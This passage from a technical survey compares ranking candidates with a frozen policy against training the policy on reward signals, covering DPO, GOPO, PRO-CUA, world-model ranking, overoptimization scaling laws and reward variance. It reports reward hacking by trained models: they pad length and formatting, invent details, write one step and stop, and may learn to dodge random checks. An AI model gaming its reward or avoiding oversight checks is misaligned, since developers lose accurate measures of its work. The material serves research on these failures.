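loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x))).

The developer can minimize this loss by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of pairs. If the pairs come directly from human comparisons, no separate reward model is needed. If a reward model ranks the candidates, DPO uses only which response won, so it treats a pair of lease answers that scored 1.9 and −0.6 the same as a pair that scored 1.9 and 1.8.

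The loss also constrains only the relative probability of the two responses. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. Halving the chosen response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth lowers the loss by the same amount. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody ranked. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says its practical effect is still poorly understood. Online versions of DPO sample new candidates from the current policy during training, so the signal can be used to score some of the responses that have gained probability.

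In *NORA-1.5*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) used this route to train a robot policy. For situations from recorded demonstrations, they sampled several action sequences from the policy and ranked them without running them on the robot. One part of the score used a world model, which predicts what follows an action, to measure how close the predicted result was to an image of the goal. The other part measured how close the candidate was to the action the human operator had taken. The operator's action is available only for recorded situations, so the full score can rank candidates for training but not while the robot is working on a new task.

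In a simulated test, DPO on the combined score raised success from 77.9% to 82.8%. When the only score was the world model's comparison with the final goal, success fell to 76.4%, mainly because the robot did worse at moving one object near another. Hung and colleagues suggest that this score doesn't account for obstacles the robot has to avoid.

In tests on a real arm, with 13 tasks and ten attempts at each, the combination that had done best in simulation raised success from 57% to only 62%. Replacing the final goal with the image a few steps ahead raised it to 70%. The simulation results thus poorly predicted which score would help most on the real robot.

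### Using ranks in the policy gradient

A group method can keep the losing candidates in the update while ignoring the size of the scores. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) changes GRPO in this way. It gives the highest-scored response in a group an advantage of 2 and the lowest an advantage of −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. Choi, Saha and colleagues reason that people's comparisons train a reward model to put responses in the right order, so its ranking may be more reliable than the gaps between its scores.

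The table shows their example of five responses to one prompt.

| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 0.0 | −0.26 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| −1.0 | −0.92 | −2 |

The score of 3.0 pulls the group average up to 0.4, so GRPO makes the second-best response less probable, while GOPO makes it more probable. If the 3.0 is an error, GOPO reduces its effect on the other four responses but still raises the probability of the overrated response the most. GOPO also treats the differences between 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1 as large, although they may be noise.

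Choi and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization and chat, with eight responses per prompt, and had GPT-5 compare the results. The 8-billion-parameter GOPO model won 52% to 61% of comparisons with the GRPO model at the same stage of training on summarization, and 46% to 59% on chat. GOPO reached GRPO's final proxy reward on held-out prompts after 50% to 70% of the training steps, and GPT-5 rated the two about equal at that point. On an instruction-following test with automatic checks, the two methods' best scores differed by less than one percentage point.

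Some of GOPO's faster training may come from its larger advantages rather than from ignoring score sizes. With eight responses, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues used the same learning rate for both. They also found that the KL divergence from the starting policy grew faster with GOPO. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would separate the benefit of using ranks from the benefit of moving further from the starting policy.

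### PRO-CUA: grading clicks that the agent never makes

Agents that operate a computer give developers a practical reason to rank actions and then train on the ranking. Trying out every candidate in a live browser is slow, and a single reward at the end of a task doesn't identify the click that caused a failure. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, have a step-level scorer grade candidate actions that the agent never carries out. Each of their ten training rounds works as follows:

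1. The current policy attempts 256 web tasks, and the program records every situation it reaches.
2. For each recorded situation, the policy proposes several new actions.
3. The scorer reads the task and the history, looks at a screenshot with the proposed click marked on it, and returns 1 if the action would help and 0 if not.
4. GRPO compares the scores within each situation and updates the policy.

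The researchers compared this with two other methods that started from the same models. One fine-tuned the policy on its successful attempts. The other used GRPO but rewarded an action for matching the one taken in a successful attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on three web benchmarks, as judged by GPT-5.

| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
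|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B, fine-tuned on successes | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| 4B, GRPO with matching | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B, before training | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| 8B, fine-tuned on successes | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| 8B, GRPO with matching | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA came first in five of the six comparisons. Most of its advantage seems to come from having more situations to learn from. When the 4B model trained only on situations from successful attempts, it scored 36.6% or 36.8% on WebVoyager with the scorer's grades, depending on the scorer, only about two points more than with matching. The full method reached 42.4%, and it could also use situations from attempts that ended in a wrong answer, where there is no correct action to match.

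The two scorers in that smaller test were GPT-5-mini, which approved about half of all actions, and a 4-billion-parameter model, which approved more than 70%. The resulting policies were almost equally good. Subtracting the group average removes much of the difference between a strict scorer and a lenient one.

He and colleagues also argue that training tolerates scoring errors better than best-of-N does, because one wrong preference decides an action under best-of-N, while a training update averages over many preferences. They didn't test this by using the scorer to rank actions for a frozen policy. The argument is sound for random errors. If a scorer has a 75% chance of ordering each of 1,000 similar pairs correctly, ranking makes about 250 wrong choices, while training averages about 750 signals in the right direction with 250 in the wrong one. But averaging doesn't remove consistent errors.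 If a scorer is right only 45% of the time on some type of action, training on its scores moves the policy in the wrong direction overall, and more data makes that outcome more likely.

### Learning from predicted next states

A step-level scorer judges an action without seeing its result. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict the result first. Their agent plays text games in which it carries out household tasks or elementary science experiments and receives a reward of 1 only if it finishes. At each step, the policy samples four actions. A world model predicts the text the game would print after each one, and a critic estimates the probability of eventual success from the predicted situation.

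These estimates were first used to rank actions for a frozen policy in ALFWorld, the household game. Executing a single sampled action succeeded in 54.4% of games, and choosing the most common of the four sampled actions succeeded in 56.9%. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value succeeded in 66.4%, and estimating value from the game's real response to each action raised this to 70.4%.

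Then they trained the same policy on the same kind of ranking. It played 500 new games, which gave 8,042 situations with at least two different candidates. If one of the four samples was the preferred action, it received an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25 each. One pass of PPO over this data, with no reward from the game, raised the policy's success rate when acting without ranking from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training on the most common action instead left it at 56.9%. A single update gave the policy most of the benefit of ranking, and the agent no longer needed the world model or the critic.

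However, the critic was unreliable. Gao and colleagues estimated the true chances of success for 195 pairs of actions by playing each action out three times. The critic ordered 57% of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53% on the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps in value and 71% on the quarter with the largest.

Their full training method, WM-PPO, therefore tests the rankings as it goes. For every main attempt at a task, the program returns to three earlier points, tries a different action if the policy proposes one, and plays to the end. It sorts these real comparisons into three groups by the predicted gap in value and calculates g, the average amount by which the preferred action did better. A group of n comparisons then gets the weight

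w = n/(n + 40) × g/0.05,

limited to between 0 and 1, or 0 if n is below 20. With 60 comparisons and an average gain of 0.03, the weight is 0.36. If the preferred actions did no better in reality, the weight is 0 and rankings with similar gaps don't affect the policy. Ordinary PPO updates on real rewards continue alongside, and the average predicted value of the four candidates serves as an extra training target for the critic.

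The table shows success rates for the trained policies acting alone. The last two rows each come from a single training run, and the others are averages of three runs.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a similar number of game steps | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO with more game steps | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| WM-PPO | 87.5 | 52.9 |
| WM-PPO without the extra critic target | 88.4 | 47.2 |
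| The same branching attempts, without training on rankings | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| Rankings from a world model that stops learning | 76.3 | 38.7 |
| PPO plus training on the most common action | 17.2 | 25.0 |

Comparing the fourth and fifth rows isolates the effect of training on the rankings, about 10 points on ALFWorld and 6 on ScienceWorld. Several recent refinements of PPO did about as well as WM-PPO on ALFWorld, and the best of them reached 46.5% on ScienceWorld. WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO with a similar number of game steps, so it makes most sense where trying actions is slow or expensive.

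The world model had to keep learning because the policy kept changing. Late in one ScienceWorld run, rankings with large gaps agreed with real outcomes 88% to 93% of the time when the world model was still learning, but only 53% to 64% when it had stopped.

Training on the most common action gave the worst results. One pass over these labels had made no difference to the ALFWorld policy, but repeating the process throughout training lowered its success rate from 27.0% to 17.2%. Each round made the policy choose its most common actions even more often, whether or not they helped, and the resulting policy then produced the next round's labels.

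## Ranking and updating compared with the same signal

A fair comparison of ranking and updating uses the same signal for both, on similar prompts and from the same starting policy. Researchers also have to decide how much ranking is equivalent to a given amount of training, because 256 candidates and 600 training steps have no obvious common unit. They usually match the two by KL divergence, and that choice affects which method looks better.

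### Scaling laws from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an influential early comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty.

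With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy. In the first formula, the gain returns to zero at twice the distance d where it peaks, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. In the second, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

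Some made-up coefficients show the difference in scale. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-N peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates, and is a quarter below its peak at a divergence of 9, or about 22,000 candidates. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at a divergence of 20 and is a quarter below its peak at 64. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then also fit the results of a test with 60,000.

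Reinforcement learning improved the true reward more slowly per unit of KL divergence than ranking did, and it also overoptimized more slowly. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same true reward, but its true reward peaked higher. A developer who knew when to stop training could therefore have reached a higher true reward than by ranking with the same signal.

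Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the true reward. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal behavior

Best-of-N changes a response's probability only according to how its score ranks, so it only shifts probability toward higher-scoring responses. Training changes weights that affect every response, and some of the resulting changes are unrelated to the score. Suppose a policy opened 1% of its answers with "Certainly" before training and opens all of them that way afterward. That change alone adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence, which is slightly more than the total from best-of-256, and the answers may be no better or worse.

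A small change to the policy can also do more harm than a large one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely outputs. All three are worthless, but a faulty proxy scores the second 1 and the others 0. Raising the first output's probability to 70% and splitting the rest equally between the other two gives a KL divergence of 0.28 and lowers the average proxy error from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second output's probability to 40%, taking the difference from the third, gives a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the average error to 0.40.

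Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compared best-of-N with an idealized update that has no such side effects. Instead of training a policy, they stored 8,192 responses to each prompt and weighted them as soft best-of-N does, to approximate perfect training with a KL penalty. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, and they trained the proxy on M comparisons, varying M from 600 to 300,000.

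For both methods, the highest true reward grew roughly as √log M. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-N and 99.1% for the idealized update. The ideal outcome of training therefore responds to more data much as best-of-N does, which suggests that the differences in the 2022 results come largely from how training moves a policy.

Aouad and colleagues also proved, in a model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain grows at most in proportion to √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Moving the policy further therefore raises this limit only until K is about log M. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would raise that threshold by only 4.6.

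### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent comparison with real training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They started from small Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on the same conversations, and trained a reward model from each family on comparisons from one shared pool. The Qwen reward model was more accurate with equal data, so they trained it on only 3,000 comparisons and the Llama reward model on 20,000. Both then ordered 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They used the average score of two much larger reward models as the true reward.

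For ranking, they sampled 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For updating, they ran 600 steps of RLOO with a small KL penalty, using 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. They measured the share of the proxy gain that the true reward didn't match:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in true reward)/(gain in proxy reward).

Both rewards are measured in standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 2 and the true reward by 1.2, the unbacked share is the remaining 0.8 divided by 2, or 40%. A negative share means that the true reward rose more than the proxy.

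| Policy | Reward model | Best-of-N, KL of 4 | Training, KL of 4 | Training, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

At equal KL divergence, training had the lower unbacked share in three of the four pairings, though these shares don't show which method had gained more true reward by that point. Training then continued to a KL divergence between 112 and 261, whereas best-of-256 can't exceed 4.55. In one run, the unbacked share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. True reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the later proxy gain was unbacked.

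The true reward didn't start to fall under best-of-N with up to 256 candidates. Under training, it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for keeping this decline small, and a run with a weaker penalty did show a larger decline. Better reward models also helped. In a separate ranking test with 64 candidates, the average unbacked share fell from 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% with those trained on 80,000.

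To find which habits earned the unbacked reward, the researchers removed one habit at a time from finished responses and rescored them. When the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model, the contribution of formatting such as bullet points was negative at step 100, but by step 600 it accounted for 35% of the increase in unbacked reward. They found no such contribution from formatting under best-of-N. Unlike ranking, training can build up a habit over hundreds of rounds, because each round samples from a policy in which the habit is already slightly stronger.

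The habits that the researchers could remove by rule accounted for only 6% to 30% of the unbacked reward from training. Longer responses were associated with another 14% to 30%, which partly overlaps with formatting. The researchers therefore also tested the trained policies with questions about nonexistent studies, laws and towns, and with ordinary factual questions. The table gives percentages of responses, averaged over three training runs for each trained policy.

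| Policy | Invented details about nonexistent things | Didn't answer a factual question | Answered it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83 | 10 | 41 |
| Llama before training | 95 | 21 | 35 |
| Qwen, trained on Qwen reward model | 97 | 10 | 35 |
| Llama, trained on Qwen reward model | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen, trained on Llama reward model | 17 | 67 | 21 |
| Llama, trained on Llama reward model | 30 | 98 | 2 |

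Both policies already invented details most of the time, and training on the Qwen reward model made them do so almost always. Training on the Llama reward model changed behavior much more. The policies trained on it invented far less but mostly stopped answering factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The two reward models had the same pairwise accuracy, but training on them produced opposite habits. Wang and colleagues didn't test best-of-N on these questions, so it isn't known how far ranking alone would have had the same effects.

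In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a step-level scorer learned another shortcut. It wrote one correct step and stopped, which earned a high score without solving the problem. Ranking with the same scorer would also favor such a response, but only if the original policy produced one.

### Random checks during training

Wang and colleagues also tried giving training occasional access to the true reward. In these runs, with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, a response had a probability p of being checked. An unchecked response received its proxy reward as usual. A checked one received

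true reward − F × max(0, proxy reward − true reward − τ),

where τ is a tolerance and F sets the size of the fine. They held p × F at 1, so that rare checks carried large fines and frequent checks small ones. Because the true reward now entered training, they judged the results mainly by how often two language models preferred the final policy's responses to the starting policy's.

| Responses checked | F | Win rate | Unbacked share |
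|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5%, without a fine | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8%, chosen by a rule | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| All, without a fine | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, probably because a very large penalty lets a few responses dominate an update. The penalty also seems to matter, since checking 5% of responses without one helped less.

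The rule in the sixth row checked a response when the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama one did. Per check, it worked about as well as choosing responses at random. The researchers set the rule to check 5% of responses, but the share rose to 8% as the policy changed. They also found slightly more responses than expected just below the rule's threshold, which could be an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid checks, but the difference from random checking was within the margin of error.

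Checking 5% of responses in a 600-step run takes about 15,000 true scores, which is affordable if a larger reward model provides them but expensive if human experts do.

Two common remedies led to lower win rates than having no checks. The win rate fell to 60.4% with a length penalty and to 61.4% when using the lower of two reward models' scores. The second remedy also cut the unbacked share to 22%, so a lower unbacked share doesn't guarantee responses that judges prefer.

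### Training on a reward learned from examples

In their work on PARED, Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same kind of reward they used in the ranking test described earlier. They refitted the classifiers to the policy's latest responses as training went on. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's, ignoring ties.

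| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 example responses | 79.0% |
| PARED from the original model | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED with frozen classifiers | 58.1% |

PARED added almost 7 points to fine-tuning on the same examples, so the examples contained information that fine-tuning alone had not used. But with frozen classifiers, training undid much of the benefit of fine-tuning. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the examples, because the classifiers had learned to associate length with good responses. By the end of training, the classifiers scored the policy's responses above the examples in about 92% of pairs. With refitted classifiers, responses stayed near 650 tokens. When the researchers removed length from the classifiers' inputs, frozen and refitted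 classifiers led to nearly the same win rates, 83.7% and 84.6%.

These results don't show that training uses the reward better than ranking does. The ranking test used a different policy and compared the responses it selected with those it rejected, while the training test compared the trained policy with the original model. The reward also changed during the most successful training runs. A direct comparison would use one frozen reward both to rank the fine-tuned Qwen model's responses and to train that model.

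### Training can make later ranking less useful

A developer may want to train a policy and then rank its candidates. The usual test for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is also the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. On CodeContests programming problems, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%.

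For example, suppose a policy solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. The average chance of solving a problem rises from 26% to 50% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 96% to 50% with 128. The old policy is already slightly better with four attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the loss occurs mainly on problems the original policy rarely solves. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct solution 85% of the time, so training may settle on a wrong approach before it samples a right one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a related limit in a simplified model where problems share solution strategies. Once the strategies become specialized, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

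Despite both results, training can still extend what a policy solves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above that of the original model. Training on problems with higher success rates could produce larger declines.

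Bagirov and colleagues tried to prevent the loss by training directly for best-of-k, using an objective called max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. In effect, each response is credited with the average of the best scores in all the groups of k that include it. The four lease answers from earlier scored −0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.9. With k = 2, each answer belongs to three pairs, and averaging the higher score in each pair gives credits of 1.07, 1.07, 1.23 and 1.90. The two worst answers get the same credit because neither lowers the result when a better answer is present. The policy can therefore keep trying unusual solutions with less penalty than under ordinary training.

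The table compares the two objectives after one pass through the training data. Each entry is the average share of tests passed, either by one program or by the best of 128.

| Training | CodeContests, one | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
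| max@k | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

On CodeContests, max@k lost three points with one program and gained almost two with 128. On LiveCodeBench, ordinary training also improved the best of 128, and four passes through the data raised it to 0.627, higher than max@k after one pass. The loss under ordinary training is therefore a risk but doesn't always happen, so developers should measure it.

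Ranking can also stop helping a robot policy as training continues. In the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), a robot had to twist in a light bulb. Ranking eight candidate actions with a critic cut the first trained checkpoint's average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9, about as good as the second checkpoint without ranking. But ranking made the second and third checkpoints worse. The report suggests that ranking mainly helps a policy explore, and that this exploration can harm a policy that has nearly finished learning.

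*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) also found that extra computation helped later policies less. When the scorer had learned from only 10,000 attempts, training the agent on its scores eventually reduced the agent's success rate, even as the scores kept rising.

### Costs and risks

*StarOR* (2026) sampled candidate programs for a set of optimization problems and chose among them by agreement between their answers. Going from 2 to 32 candidates raised accuracy from 12% to 25%, but it also increased tokens per problem from 8,600 to 142,000 and waiting time from 37 to 104 seconds.

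Whether training or ranking takes less compute depends on the number of later queries. The 600-step runs by Wang and colleagues each generated about 307,000 responses and took 7.4 to 8.8 hours on four A100 GPUs. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per query, so it would match that number after about 20,500 queries. The break-even point would come later, because training also computes gradients. This comparison assumes that both methods give equally good answers. Ranking is likely to take less compute for a few valuable queries, while training usually will for a service with millions of users.

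| | Ranking a frozen policy | Updating the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per query | N responses and N scores, plus the wait for the slowest candidate | One response, unless the developer also ranks |
| One-off cost | Building and testing the scorer | The same, plus sampling, scoring and gradient steps for the whole training run |
| Reach beyond existing candidates | None: the policy must already produce a good response among the N | Can make rare good responses common and, over many rounds, reach responses that were almost never sampled before |
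| Reversibility | Switch off the scorer | Restore the saved weights |
| Typical failure | Picks a rare response that the scorer overrates, more often as N grows | Learns a habit that the scorer overrates and repeats it on new prompts; may lose rare correct solutions |

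## Which measurements of a signal predict that training on it will work

Wang and colleagues compared two reward models that were equally accurate, yet policies trained on them learned opposite habits. A training run costs far more than a test of the signal, so developers would like a test that predicts such outcomes. Pairwise accuracy, the test they use most, did not predict the difference in this case.

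### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of candidate pairs that a signal puts in the same order as the true reward. If a person preferred the first of two summaries and the reward model scores it higher, the pair counts as correct. Random guessing gets about 50% of pairs right.

Developers like this test because it needs only labeled comparisons, the same kind of data they use to train reward models. The result also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so the test can compare a reward model whose scores run from −5 to 5 with a judge that only names a winner.

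Ranking uses only the order of the scores, so a signal that orders every pair correctly always gives the top score to the best of the N candidates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this and shows that this guarantee doesn't hold for training. An imperfect signal needs the separate check on the highest scores described earlier, even for ranking, because average accuracy can hide errors there.

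*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well accuracy predicts both uses. Its 1,865 prompts test factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. On most prompts, a signal has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. This is harder than ordering pairs, because a signal that is right on 90% of pairs would put the correct response first only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

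Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from one policy, the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on these tests was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The benchmark is therefore a good guide for choosing a reward model to rank responses.

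They then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained by DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark accuracy led to worse policies, but those with accuracy anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same result, close to that of DPO.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this. They had either started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model or learned from preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models come from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training was enough to hurt performance. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward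 model. They tested only reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, which paired reward models and policies across the Qwen and Llama families, a reward model from the policy's own family had no consistent advantage.

Best-of-N results don't reliably predict whether training will work either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three methods of fitting a reward model gave similar best-of-N results with a small Llama policy, but in PPO training, the true reward soon deteriorated with two of them.

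### Why an accurate signal can train slowly

Razin and colleagues trace part of the problem to reward variance, which measures how widely a signal spreads its scores over the outputs that a given policy is likely to produce. For one prompt, it is

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − r̄)²] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where y and y′ are independent samples from the policy and r̄ is the average score. The second form shows that the variance is large when two typical responses get clearly different scores. This is not the variance of the gradient estimate, which is noise that developers try to reduce.

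In the three-action example from earlier, the rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give a variance of 0.15. If the scores were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the variance would be 0.00006. Best-of-4 would choose exactly as before, but every slope in the policy gradient would be 50 times smaller. With the same step size, training would take about 50 times as many steps to reach the same point.

The proof that accuracy isn't enough has three parts:

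1. The time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. It holds because the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient, so training can't quickly leave the flat region.
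2. A signal can order every output correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Its accuracy is 100%, but its variance can be as small as one likes, so training can be as slow as one likes.
3. A second signal gives one good output a much higher score than everything else and orders the rest backwards. With 1,000 possible outputs, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, namely those that include the good output. Training on it still quickly makes that output more probable, provided the policy already produces it sometimes.

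The proof assumes exact gradients, and the comparison between the two signals also assumes that each output has its own logit. Razin and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the best signal depends on the policy. A signal that singles out one response is useful for a policy that sometimes produces it, but of little use for a policy that almost never does, because all of that policy's likely responses get the same score.

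Multiplying every score by 50 increases the variance of the scores but may not improve training. Razin and colleagues argue that when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, which the multiplication also magnifies. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change their results.

When a checker returns only 1 or 0, a policy that passes with probability p has a reward variance of p(1 − p). This variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the attempts pass, and falls to about 0.02 at a 2% pass rate. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) discusses using it to choose training prompts, but cautions that it is only part of the gradient. The gradient also depends on how the weights affect the probability of each response, which can differ between prompts.

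### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They used the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labeled by ArmoRM, varying how many were between the policy's own responses and how many were between responses already in UltraFeedback. A sixth signal was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. They put all the signals on a common scale before measuring the variance.

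| Signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

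The policy was trained with RLOO on each signal, and the gain in true reward was measured after one pass through the prompts. Across the six signals other than ArmoRM itself, the gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect signals raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

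The negative correlation between on-policy accuracy and gain is due to the squeezed signal, which combines perfect accuracy with far lower variance than any ordinary reward model in the test. Among the five ordinary reward models, accuracy on the policy's responses and reward variance always rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The test also included only six signals. The rank correlation between variance and gain was 0.71, and a random ordering of six items would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

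The table gives developers a reason to be careful about which responses they use to measure accuracy. The reward model trained on none of the policy's own responses is the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback responses, but it has the lowest on-policy accuracy and the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

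The training runs were also short, at six passes through the prompts, and the correlations cover only the first pass. In longer runs on the imperfect signals, the true reward leveled off sooner than with ArmoRM itself and sometimes fell. More accurate signals also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. Variance is therefore mainly useful for predicting how fast the policy improves early in training, while accuracy is more useful for predicting how long gains in the signal will reflect gains in the true reward.

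In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. The reward model that gave the highest true reward differed from policy to policy.

### Errors that matter for ranking but not for training

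Accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, even though some affect training more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort scoring errors by their effect on the policy gradient. An output that scores below the policy's average generally loses probability, so it hardly matters if its low score is inaccurate. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces also have little effect, because each output's term in the gradient is multiplied by its probability.

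Some errors in the signal even help training. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. With the true reward, training first makes the mediocre output almost certain and then stalls there for a long time. If the signal wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. In best-of-N, the same error does harm whenever the best output is missing from the candidates, because the mediocre output then scores no higher than the bad ones.

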